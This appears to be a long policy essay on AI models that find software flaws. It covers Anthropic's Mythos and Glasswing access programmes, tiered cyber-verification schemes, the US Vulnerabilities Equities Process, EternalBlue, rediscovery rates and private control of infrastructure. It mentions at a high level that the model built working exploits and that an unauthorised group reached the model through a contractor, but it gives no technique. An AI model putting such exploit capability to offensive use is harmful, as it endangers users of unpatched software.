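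But repairing the operating system does not fix mistakes in the program that records drug doses, which may become the easiest way in once the operating system is more secure. The hospital's IT staff also have more updates to install. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP wrote that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

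Open-source projects do not depend on membership in the same way, because their code is public and Anthropic can scan it without making anyone a member. In wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, Mythos Preview found a flaw and built an exploit that would let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The library now has a patch, which protects each product that includes it once the product's maker and users update.

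Volunteer-run projects mostly lack people to deal with the reports, as the backlog of unpatched flaws shows. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. The fund again provides credits, though some are for groups that patch flaws. In October, the company also began offering projects free regular scans, which by themselves would add to the volunteers' backlog.

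### ENISA's wait

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was outside Glasswing at the launch. *Anthropic opens Mythos*, from heise online, reports that access at that point went mainly to American companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic did, however, let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos Preview early on.

European officials lobbied for access, and in late May Anthropic offered it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would be the first EU agency to join. The next day, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that ENISA and NATO had received access. ENISA, at least, did not have it yet. Heise wrote that the conditions and timing were still open, and the two sides negotiated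 for months over what ENISA could use and how.

The US government's action in June then shut foreigners out of Mythos 5 altogether. When the government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, only approved American organisations regained access. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, later confirmed that ENISA had the model and was testing it. ENISA may use it only for defence.

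By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. According to an unnamed insider, the British institute did not get it either. So early access to one model did not guarantee access to the next, even for the government body whose tests had supplied some of the best public evidence on the first.

The terms Anthropic published in October should help, because they move existing Glasswing members into a tier that includes Mythos 5.1 and later models. But Anthropic vets the organisations in that tier with the US government, which may therefore have a say in whether an EU agency continues to get access to new models.

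CPO Magazine reports that OpenAI also promised European bodies a cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for similar testing. The EU was therefore not wholly dependent on one company. The Commission and ENISA are now working on a European plan for access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. European officials could test models on the platform, but they would still need developers to supply them.

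### Critics of the hand-picked list

Schneier and Lie think Anthropic is trying to act responsibly, but they object to a private company deciding alone which parts of the world's critical infrastructure to defend first. The company has limited staff and expertise and will miss things. If it misses a flaw in the software that runs a hospital or power grid, people who "never had a say" will suffer.

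Commercial interests complicate the choice. Axios describes selective access as a way for AI companies to keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers while making money from them. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with security firms that were not included at launch. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own cloud services. None of this proves favouritism, and an impartial official would almost certainly have started with Microsoft and Google too. Such an official might not have picked JPMorganChase as the only named bank, and the launch announcement does not explain that choice.

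Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, by an adviser who helped design the board that reviews Meta's content decisions, is more hopeful. It treats Glasswing as a possible start on industry-wide self-regulation, preferably under an independent body. But it warns that a badly designed version could become a cartel, with competitors begging for licences that Anthropic and other established companies have reasons to withhold.

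Anthropic's main reply is that a general release would have been worse. In May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a Mythos-class model, and that releasing one without them would let almost anyone exploit flawed software cheaply. This is a strong argument against a general release in April, when nearly all the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched and even people without security training could use it to get a working exploit.

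It is a much weaker answer to Schneier and Lie, who wanted funded access for academics and for specialists in fields such as medical devices and industrial control, rather than a general release. They also wanted independent audits and published performance figures. Wider access also carries risks. A reader of Schneier's blog asked how much the danger of abuse would grow once professors shared the model with their graduate students.

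Anthropic later found ways to extend access beyond 50 organisations without opening it to everybody. Since August, business customers have been able to use Claude Security to run Mythos 5 on code they own. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot tell the model to write an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build the model into their products on similar terms. A hospital supplier could use either route without anyone first deciding that an attack on it would affect 100 million people. Anthropic says it had to develop safeguards before widening access, and outsiders cannot easily judge whether it could have done so sooner.

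The doubts of Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, suggest that the people left out may also have lost less than the argument assumes. Anthropic accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, though it says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. If that is right, the hospital supplier in the example could have found and fixed many of its flaws with the help of public models during the 20 weeks it waited. Paying for the work would have been a bigger problem for the supplier than the wait.

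### Access by application

OpenAI presented its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, as fairer. It began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that in April the company added higher tiers for people who gave more proof that they were defenders. Free Systems quotes OpenAI as saying that its methods "avoid arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use and who doesn't", and interprets this as indirect criticism of Glasswing.

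The programme is now called Daybreak. An individual who wants the basic tier must be an adult on an eligible paid plan, verify their identity and set up a physical security key. OpenAI then relaxes some safeguards on its ordinary models so they refuse fewer requests for defensive work.

In October, Anthropic moved in the same direction. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a single scheme, open to applications, that combines Glasswing with an older programme for security professionals. The two companies' arrangements now look rather alike:

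| | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI: Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work | Defense tier, for individuals and organisations | Blue tier, for individuals and organisations |
| Authorised practice attacks | Red Team tier, for organisations, up to 75 users each | Red tier, for organisations |
| Most restricted access | Specialized tier, for organisations that test critical systems, up to 25 users each | GPT-6 Cyber, for Red organisations with a separate approval |
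| Strongest cyber models in the basic tier | Yes, with more safeguards than in higher tiers | No |

Published rules reduce the developer's discretion in the basic tiers. Anthropic's current guide, *Cyber Verification Program*, asks applicants to prove who they are, describe their security work and, if they are organisations, confirm a few precautions. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The small hospital supplier and a volunteer who maintains a software library could both apply if they had a paid plan.

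Developers have more discretion over who gets access at the higher tiers. Anthropic lists the evidence it wants from applicants to its Red Team tier, such as professional certificates or recent public credit for discovering a flaw, but warns that it may still reject applicants who have it. OpenAI likewise says that approval is not automatic, even for paying customers. Its criteria include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity "ecosystem", which a well-known company will find easier to demonstrate than an obscure one.

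The Specialized tier, which Glasswing's members are joining, has the fewest fixed rules. Applicants must show that they may lawfully test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers, and explain what they cannot do with Red Team access. Anthropic reviews each case in depth with the US government and sets no target for how long the review takes. This may let either Anthropic or the US government keep a foreign grid operator waiting.

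A developer can also change how useful a tier is without rejecting anyone. People with OpenAI's Blue tier get fewer refusals than other customers from several older models, but not from GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic will tighten its security conditions for the Defense tier on 15 December. It may narrow or withdraw a member's access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Applicants it turns down can reapply after seven days, but its guide mentions no appeal and no duty to give reasons.

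An applicant that Anthropic or OpenAI refuses can try the other company, and some organisations, including Sophos, belong to both Glasswing and OpenAI's partner programme. As long as the two companies' models are about equally good, having an alternative limits each developer's power over defenders more than its written rules do.

Wider access may add to what a developer knows about unpatched flaws. Anthropic requires most members of its programme to let it keep data from their use of the models so that it can watch for misuse. The precaution is sensible, but records of a search for flaws will often describe some that nobody has patched yet. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep this data in cloud storage that they control.

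## How intelligence agencies handle secret software flaws

Anthropic chose which defenders to help first, but it intended the flaws to be fixed. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw may keep it secret in order to use it. The United States has written rules for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, and they are the closest comparison to what an AI developer does.

### Why agencies keep some flaws

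The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence for the United States, can use a zero-day to get into a foreign ministry's network. If it reports the flaw, the maker will patch it, and the NSA will lose that access as its targets update. eWeek's *Should Leaked Exploits Be Revealed by the NSA?* quotes an official argument that disclosure can mean giving up intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack or reveal even worse flaws that adversaries are using. Rob Joyce, the White House official who published the current rules in 2017, wanted to keep some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). Police forces also buy hacking tools when they cannot get past the encryption on a suspect's phone (Ofonagoro, *AI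 Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, 2026).

An American hospital may run the same software as a foreign ministry that an intelligence agency wants to spy on, so keeping a flaw secret can leave the hospital exposed. This divides the government. According to OODA Loop's *Vulnerabilities, the Search for Buried Treasure, and the US Government*, the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security departments are likely to lean towards disclosing flaws, and the military and intelligence agencies towards keeping them secret.

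Agencies may keep fewer flaws than people imagine. When Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, asked the audience at a hacker conference in 2016 how many the NSA had, most guessed hundreds. His own estimate, based on interviews, public documents and budget figures, was dozens (Fortune, 2016). *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) mentions a Columbia estimate of 50 to 250. Anthropic privately holds many more, perhaps in the low thousands, but most of those are waiting to be reported, whereas an agency selects flaws it can use against particular targets.

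### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

"Equities" is Washington jargon for the interests that different agencies have in a decision. The US government created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2010 to weigh those interests, and kept it classified until 2014. But the journalist Kim Zetter, in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, quotes Michael Daniel, a cybersecurity adviser to President Obama, as saying that until 2013 only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it held, and it did so internally.

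The current rules are in the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the charter. They work as follows:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, not yet public, sends a description to a secretariat that the NSA runs. It recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it.
2. Within one business day, the secretariat notifies the other agencies on the Equities Review Board. They have five business days to respond if the flaw affects their work.
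3. If the agencies disagree, they try to reach a consensus. If they cannot, the board votes.
4. An agency that loses the vote can take the dispute to the National Security Council, which advises the president.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw normally tells the maker within seven business days. If the decision is to keep it, the board reconsiders a year later, or within one business day if the government learns that criminals or foreign adversaries are exploiting the flaw.

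Ten government bodies sit on the board: the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the White House budget office. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and the FBI through the Justice Department. The board includes no software makers or members of the public.

The board presumes it should disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. It considers how widely people use the software, how much harm an attack could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether enough users would install a patch to outweigh the harm of alerting attackers. It weighs these factors against how valuable the flaw is for operations and whether the agency has another way to get the same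 result. It also considers commercial and diplomatic consequences. The board can compromise by warning only selected organisations or limiting how agencies use the flaw.

Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zetter that there is no reliable formula for judging these risks. Even Microsoft struggles to judge them, because other companies build its code into medical devices and banking machines without its knowledge.

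Agencies need not submit a flaw for review if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government on similar terms, though they must tell the board's chair about it. According to Zetter, sellers want non-disclosure agreements when they plan to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers some of the flaws that others are most likely to obtain.

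Since 2019, the law has required an annual classified report to the congressional intelligence committees and a short public appendix. When Zetter wrote about the process in early 2025, only one appendix had appeared. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including ten it had decided to keep in earlier years. The appendix omits the number of flaws the government kept, and the number patched is unknown because the intelligence agencies do not collect it.

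Officials used to say that they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws that went through review. If the 29 new disclosures in 2023 were 90% of that year's new submissions, the board kept about three secret. Outsiders cannot check this, and the percentage excludes flaws exempt from review. Senator Ron Wyden published the appendix, and one of his aides complained that the public also cannot see how often agencies that use flaws outvote those that defend against them.

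### EternalBlue

The best-known failure involved a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. The NSA wrote an exploit for it, EternalBlue, that could take over an unpatched computer without the user clicking on anything. The Washington Post later reported that the agency had used the exploit for more than five years. The government has not said whether the equities board reviewed the flaw.

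In August 2016, an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The group published EternalBlue on 14 April.

On 12 May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The British government put the cost to the service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

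NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread to companies around the world. It also used stolen passwords, so it could get into patched computers on the same network. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no way to recover their files. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and the White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

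If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier, far fewer computers would have been vulnerable to EternalBlue in 2017. But WannaCry struck two months after the patch, so slow patching was also to blame. The Trump administration released the Vulnerabilities Equities Process charter that November. The Washington Times (2017) reported growing concern at the time that the government was hoarding exploits and losing hacking tools.

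Agencies can also give away secrets by using them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using a version of related NSA tools since March 2016, more than a year before the leak. Symantec thought the group might have copied them after observing an NSA attack. A developer that finds flaws but never uses them against anyone does not run this risk.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

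Someone else can also find a secret flaw independently, which researchers call rediscovery. Keeping a flaw secret adds little danger for other users when rediscovery is rare, but the danger grows as rediscovery becomes more common, because attackers are more likely to find the same flaw soon.

Two studies from 2017 reached different estimates of how often outsiders find the same flaws. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, published by the US research institute RAND, Ablon and Bogart examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private source. The flaws stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years. Outsiders found and publicised about 5.76% of them over a year, and less than 1% over 90 days.

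In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris looked for duplicate reports among 2,679 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone operating system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. Nearly all the flaws were of high or critical severity. A second, independent party had reported 340 of them, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL, whose records of duplicates are patchy.

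The table applies these rates to a store of 1,000 flaws. The five-year column assumes that the same share of the remaining secrets leaks each year. Treating the 12.7% as an annual rate is a simplification.

| Estimate | Rate | Found by others after one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | 5.76% | 58 | 257 |
| Herr and colleagues, all software | 12.7% | 127 | 493 |
| Herr and colleagues, Android only | 21.9% | 219 | 709 |

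The difference is even greater in the first weeks. Within a month, a second party had reported 6.9% of the flaws in Chrome and 13.9% of those in Android. On RAND's figures, less than 1% would become known in three months.

The two studies measured different things. RAND's flaws came from professional exploit developers and may be unusually hard to find. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND also counted only discoveries that became public, whereas the greatest worry is a hostile agency that finds a flaw and keeps it secret. Herr and colleagues studied popular software that many people search for flaws to earn rewards, which probably raises the rediscovery rate. But they could count duplicates only until the patch came out, which lowers it.

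Neither rate clearly applies to the NSA. Herr and Schneier initially applied their rate to the agency's stockpile, but withdrew the claim because outsiders do not know what kinds of flaws the agency wants. Logan Brown, whose company sells zero-days, told Motherboard that in his experience they last about a year on average and three years at most (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*).

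Both studies also predate AI models that can search code well. Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits* describes a move from sparse to dense sampling, in which searchers who used to find a small part of the flaws in a program will increasingly find most of them. This should make rediscovery more common. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and two teams each find 100 at random. On average they will have ten in common, so the second team will know 10% of the first team's secrets. If each finds 600, they will have 360 in common, or 60% of what each team found. Teams that use similar models will probably overlap more than this, because the models tend to find the same flaws. A team with a much better model may still know of many flaws that other teams haven't found.

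More searching has already led to more disclosures. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Schneier (2026) expects the number of AI-discovered flaws to keep rising, then fall as the models run out of flaws to find. According to Ofonagoro's summary of his argument, the cryptographer Matthew Green thinks software makers could eventually fix so many flaws that governments run short of exploits. Chauvin also expects defenders to benefit eventually, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 in which patches arrive too slowly.

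A higher rate gives the equities board a reason to disclose more flaws. So does cheap AI search, because an agency that discloses one flaw can more easily find another, at least until flaws become scarce. Cheap search might also tempt agencies to use flaws quickly, before they stop working. Joyce, who in 2017 had defended keeping some flaws secret, wrote in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* (2026) that all the code people rely on had become "a liability with a clock on it". Healey and Daniel argued in *After the Flood* (September 2026) that the coming surge in AI-discovered flaws requires changes to the equities process.

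### China's 48-hour rule

The American process covers flaws that the government knows about, while China also requires companies to report flaws to the state. Since 1 September 2021, makers of software or network equipment have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The rules encourage others who find flaws to report them. They also restrict publication before a patch is ready and forbid anyone to pass an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker.

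In a 2023 paper for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares these reports with bodies linked to China's main civilian intelligence agency. Chinese spies may therefore learn about a flaw before users can protect themselves.

The Log4j case shows that companies can face pressure to report flaws to the government even when the rule may not require it. After an Alibaba engineer reported the flaw to Apache, Chinese media said the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the government. Alibaba had not made Log4j, so the 48-hour reporting duty arguably did not apply. A Chinese AI developer whose model found thousands of flaws in other people's software could expect similar pressure.

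The United States has so far relied on cooperation. *Policy Pulse* (2026) notes that the June 2026 executive order on AI explains how agencies should measure models' ability to find flaws but doesn't cover getting those flaws to defenders. Gold Eagle, a federal programme for coordinating the repair of AI-discovered flaws, is voluntary for companies, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. A compulsory version could help defenders, but it would need firm limits on who sees the reports, because otherwise it would give new flaws to agencies that have reasons to keep them secret.

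### A developer and an agency compared

The table compares the NSA with Anthropic, the developer whose handling of flaws is best documented.

| | NSA | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intelligence and military support, plus defence of government systems | Selling AI services and getting flaws fixed |
| Legal authority | May break into foreign systems under statutes and presidential orders | May not enter anyone's system without permission |
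| Secrecy | Classified, with criminal penalties for leaks | Mostly the company's choice |
| Oversight | President, courts and congressional committees | Board, investors and ordinary law |
| Duty to disclose | Government policy, with exemptions | The company's own policy |
| Theft risk | Has lost exploits, with severe damage | Could lose flaws or the model itself |
| Operational experience | Decades | Very little |

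The biggest difference is why each organisation holds flaws. If reviewers and maintainers could deal with every report at once, and Anthropic kept to its disclosure policy, its store of flaws would almost disappear. The NSA's store would stay about the same size, because the agency keeps those flaws deliberately. A developer committed to disclosure is therefore a different kind of organisation from an agency that hoards flaws, even when the developer temporarily knows about more of them.

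The NSA is more accountable to the public than a private AI developer is. In *Non-State Entities and National Security*, David Kris (2026) argues that security capabilities have moved to private companies, whose executives "don't answer to the voters", while political accountability has stayed with the state. Still, voters learn very little about what the NSA does with flaws. Anthropic publishes how many of the flaws it reports have known patches, a figure the intelligence agencies do not collect, but it decides for itself what to publish.

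Theft from an AI developer could do more harm than theft from an intelligence agency. Microsoft's patch closed the flaw behind EternalBlue on every computer that installed it. Anyone who stole the trained parameters of a Mythos-class model could keep finding new flaws, and no patch would stop them. Anthropic is not known to have suffered such a theft. But Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, relayed a Bloomberg report in April that an unauthorised group had gained access to Mythos through a contractor. Anthropic can cut off that kind of access, but it could not disable a stolen copy of the model.

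Anthropic's staff can get an exploit from the company's Mythos model overnight, but spying also requires choosing targets, hiding tracks, remaining in a network for months and making sense of stolen information. Kris notes that private companies now employ leading experts in most of these fields, so a developer could hire people with some of the experience it lacks. Intelligence agencies can also acquire the AI capability they lack, and the NSA is reportedly already using Mythos.

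Anthropic's commitment to disclosure is voluntary. No general American law requires a company that finds a flaw in someone else's software to report it, and no equities process applies to companies. Anthropic might face penalties under consumer-protection law if it secretly broke a public promise, but it is free to change the promise. The president can also rewrite most of the government's equities process, because only the reporting requirement is in statute. According to Zetter, however, the government would have to notify the congressional intelligence committees.

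## Starlink, CrowdStrike and earlier private power over infrastructure

Long before AI, some private companies had power that people now associate with states. Kris cites the British East India Company, which had its own army and came to rule much of India. In the twentieth century, governments more closely regulated the companies that mattered for security, and AT&T ran the American telephone network as a supervised monopoly. Kris notes that such rules are now narrower. An AI developer's power over critical software may therefore have more precedent than it seems to.

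Two changes have made companies more willing to limit what governments do. Traditional arms makers sell mostly to their own government and its allies, whereas technology companies depend heavily on civilian and foreign customers and so can more easily refuse an official. Armed forces also now rent services, such as satellite internet, that a company can cut off within minutes, where they used to buy equipment, such as tanks, that the manufacturer could not take back.

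### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is a satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's army came to rely on it to fly drones and aim artillery. Musk reportedly limited the service twice in September 2022.

Musk refused Ukraine's request for Starlink coverage near Crimea, which it wanted for an attack on Russian ships at Sevastopol. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography originally said that Musk had switched off existing coverage because he feared nuclear retaliation. Musk replied that there had never been any coverage to switch off, and Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed.

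Musk does seem to have switched off Starlink coverage around Kherson. Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, reports that on or about 30 September he told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas that Ukrainian troops were trying to retake. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, artillery units struggled to hit their targets, and an attempt to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav failed, though Ukraine later recaptured the town.

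SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but identified no errors. A few months before it appeared, Musk had denied that he would cut off Ukraine's service, writing that "we would never do such a thing". The evidence against him comes from anonymous sources but is fairly strong, because three people who knew of the order and several Ukrainians who knew of the blackout gave matching accounts. His motive is less certain, though the three who knew of the order believed he was worried about nuclear escalation, as were some senior American officials. Reuters could not establish how long the outage lasted.

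If the report is right, this is close to the clearest case of quasi-governmental power. The soldiers had no ready substitute, no government is known to have overruled Musk, and nobody gave Ukraine a reason. Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon in a panic, but it could explain very little.

Ukraine's position was weak partly because of how it got Starlink. SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* (2023) describes the early arrangement as a mix of private donations and a contract with an American foreign-aid agency. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced that it was buying Starlink services for Ukraine. Isaacson's biography describes Starshield, a military version that SpaceX licensed on terms that let the US government decide how to use it. These changes moved some decisions from Musk to officials. But the Pentagon would not disclose the terms of its contract for Ukraine, so outsiders cannot tell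 whether it would prevent a repeat of what happened at Kherson.

The United States still depends on SpaceX, with which it has about $22 billion in contracts. During a quarrel with President Trump in 2025, Musk threatened to decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, then withdrew the threat. Lawyers at NASA, the US space agency, had to consider whether the threat counted as notice to end a contract. Trump threatened to cancel the contracts and subsidies of Musk's companies. Lori Garver, a former deputy head of NASA, wants contracts that guarantee the government continued service. Kris reports that Britain has already changed its procurement rules to require support for a product throughout its life.

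### How CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike, which later became one of Project Glasswing's first partners, sells Falcon, a program that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. Falcon runs in the core of the Windows operating system, where it can observe nearly everything and a mistake can crash the computer. To keep up with attackers, CrowdStrike frequently sends it settings files, which Techzine's *CrowdStrike licks its wounds after catastrophic update* calls "channel files".

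On 19 July 2024 one of these files was faulty. The main problem, according to The Hacker News (2024), was that the new kind of file had 21 inputs, but the part of Falcon that read it received only 20. Nobody had noticed because earlier files of this kind never used the last input. The July file did, so Falcon tried to read a twenty-first value, went past the end of its list into memory it should not have accessed, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking tool had passed the file because it expected 21 inputs.

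CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, which Microsoft put at less than 1% of those in use. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so they could not download a correction, and staff had to delete the file from each one by hand. Just Security reports that airlines had problems for more than a week and that Fortune 500 companies had an estimated $5.4 billion in direct losses. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) says that about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again by 29 July.

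CrowdStrike apologised, and nobody suspects it acted deliberately, but the same file sent on purpose would have had the same effect. A company that can change a program deep inside its customers' computers without asking them each time can also disable those computers. So can anyone who takes over the company's update system, which is how the NotPetya attack began.

Customers accept the risk because speed is much of what they pay for. A hospital that tested each channel file for a week would be exposed in the meantime to the attacks the file describes. After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing these files in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them. This limits the damage from a mistake, but customers who wait are protected later.

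CrowdStrike's customers had more protection than the Ukrainian soldiers who relied on Starlink. They had contracts and could sue or move to a competitor, but neither could happen quickly enough to help on the day of the outage.

### The outages of November 2026

Over about a week in November 2026, several organisations had large failures, which led many people to suspect a cyberattack. The table lists the main failures.

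| Organisation | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, from 11 or 12 November | Email and other office tools worldwide | A hidden defect in a July server fix, heavy traffic and missing capacity |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 13 November | Air traffic network, stopping US departures for over four hours | Router work that flooded the network with data |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Online payments, with delays at other banks | A software bug |
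| Apple, 17 November | App Store and music service | An internal update |
| NSA, 17 November | An internal network for classified messages | Routine maintenance |

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) found no evidence that the outages had a common cause or that attackers were responsible. The government and the companies said the same. Hackers broke into an unclassified CIA system that month, but nobody has connected the breach to the outages.

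The reporters did find an indirect link to AI. As AI tools uncover flaws, organisations hurry to patch them, and hurried patches can break systems. In October, AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used for websites around the world, and authorities had urged everyone to update. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that after this patching some systems did "not come back up" and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency's phrase, "scheduled routine maintenance", is consistent with his account, since installing patches is maintenance.

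The NSA's outage is the only one in the table that an official has specifically tied to patching AI-discovered flaws. The headline of ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) comes close to explaining all the outages this way, but Clayton spoke more vaguely to Congress of "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". The FAA's trouble arose while contractors were replacing old copper wiring with fibre-optic cable. Microsoft denied that AI tools or agents had caused its failure, but it has not said what its July fix was for.

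Better evidence may never appear. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained to ABC that "no one has fully explained anything". The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated Log4j, could have been asked to investigate the failures together, but it has had no members since January 2025, according to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026). Microsoft wrote its own account of its outage, and the FAA is investigating with L3Harris, the contractor that was installing the router. Even the old board might not have settled the matter, because it had never examined an accidental outage and could not compel anyone to give evidence.

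### Microsoft and sanctions

Governments can also use a company's ability to cut people off. On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner with mostly Russian owners. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara, and employees lost access to their email and company data. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global.

Nayara sued Microsoft in Delhi. PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) quotes its complaint that Microsoft was withholding Nayara's own data, as well as products for which Nayara had "fully paid-up licences". Staff turned to an Indian email provider, Rediff. On 30 July, Nayara's lawyer told the judge that Microsoft had restored the service. Microsoft confirmed this and, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed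 Nayara Energy* (2025), said it was in talks with the EU "towards service continuity". In that statement, Microsoft did not explain why it had thought the sanctions required a cut-off or why it had changed its position. An American company had applied European law to an Indian refinery, although India had imposed no such sanctions.

A second case is more disputed. In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to his "disconnection" and had never suspended services to the court itself. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Microsoft executive Hugh Milward told British MPs that cutting Khan off was the ICC's decision,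 because the court controls its own users' accounts.

Milward may be right about who disabled the account, but disabling it was hardly a free choice. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (2026) explains that Americans who provide technology to a sanctioned person risk up to twenty years in prison or a $1 million fine. If the court had refused to disable the account, Microsoft would have had to choose between following its customer's wishes and complying with US sanctions.

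### Whose power is it?

In a 2019 article in *International Security*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called the power behind such sanctions "weaponized interdependence". Many international networks grow around a few hubs, because a newcomer gains most by joining the hub that everyone else uses. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and cut people off from it. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian organisation through which banks send payment messages. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials used its records to trace terrorists' money, and in 2012 Western governments had it disconnect Iranian banks.

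A serious objection is that this power weakens with use, because people who have been cut off, or fear they will be, look for another supplier. In October 2025 the ICC confirmed that it was switching from Microsoft Office to OpenDesk, open-source software from a German public company. But a year after the first sanctions the court was still using Microsoft, and Jennifer Tridgell, a lawyer who studies its technology, expected "a long road" ahead. The power does seem to weaken with use, but more slowly than the objection suggests.

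Farrell and Newman's argument is mainly about states, and it fits Kherson badly because no government is known to have asked Musk to do anything. The political scientist Ian Bremmer has a theory that fits better. In *The Technopolar Moment*, a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that the biggest technology companies are geopolitical powers in their own right, that they set the rules in a digital space governments do not fully control, and that states have to negotiate with them.

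Stephen Walt replied in *Foreign Policy* that states remain far stronger than companies because only states have territory, laws and armed forces. The penalties Microsoft faces and SpaceX's reliance on government contracts support his argument. But a company can switch off a service in minutes, and a state takes weeks or months to force it to comply, so Washington's power to punish SpaceX later did not help an artillery unit that had just lost its connection.

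### Reach without a switch

Private control over critical systems is therefore an old problem. AI developers extend it to software that they neither make nor operate.

| Company | Systems it can reach | Direct way to disable them |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Its subscribers' terminals | Switch off coverage |
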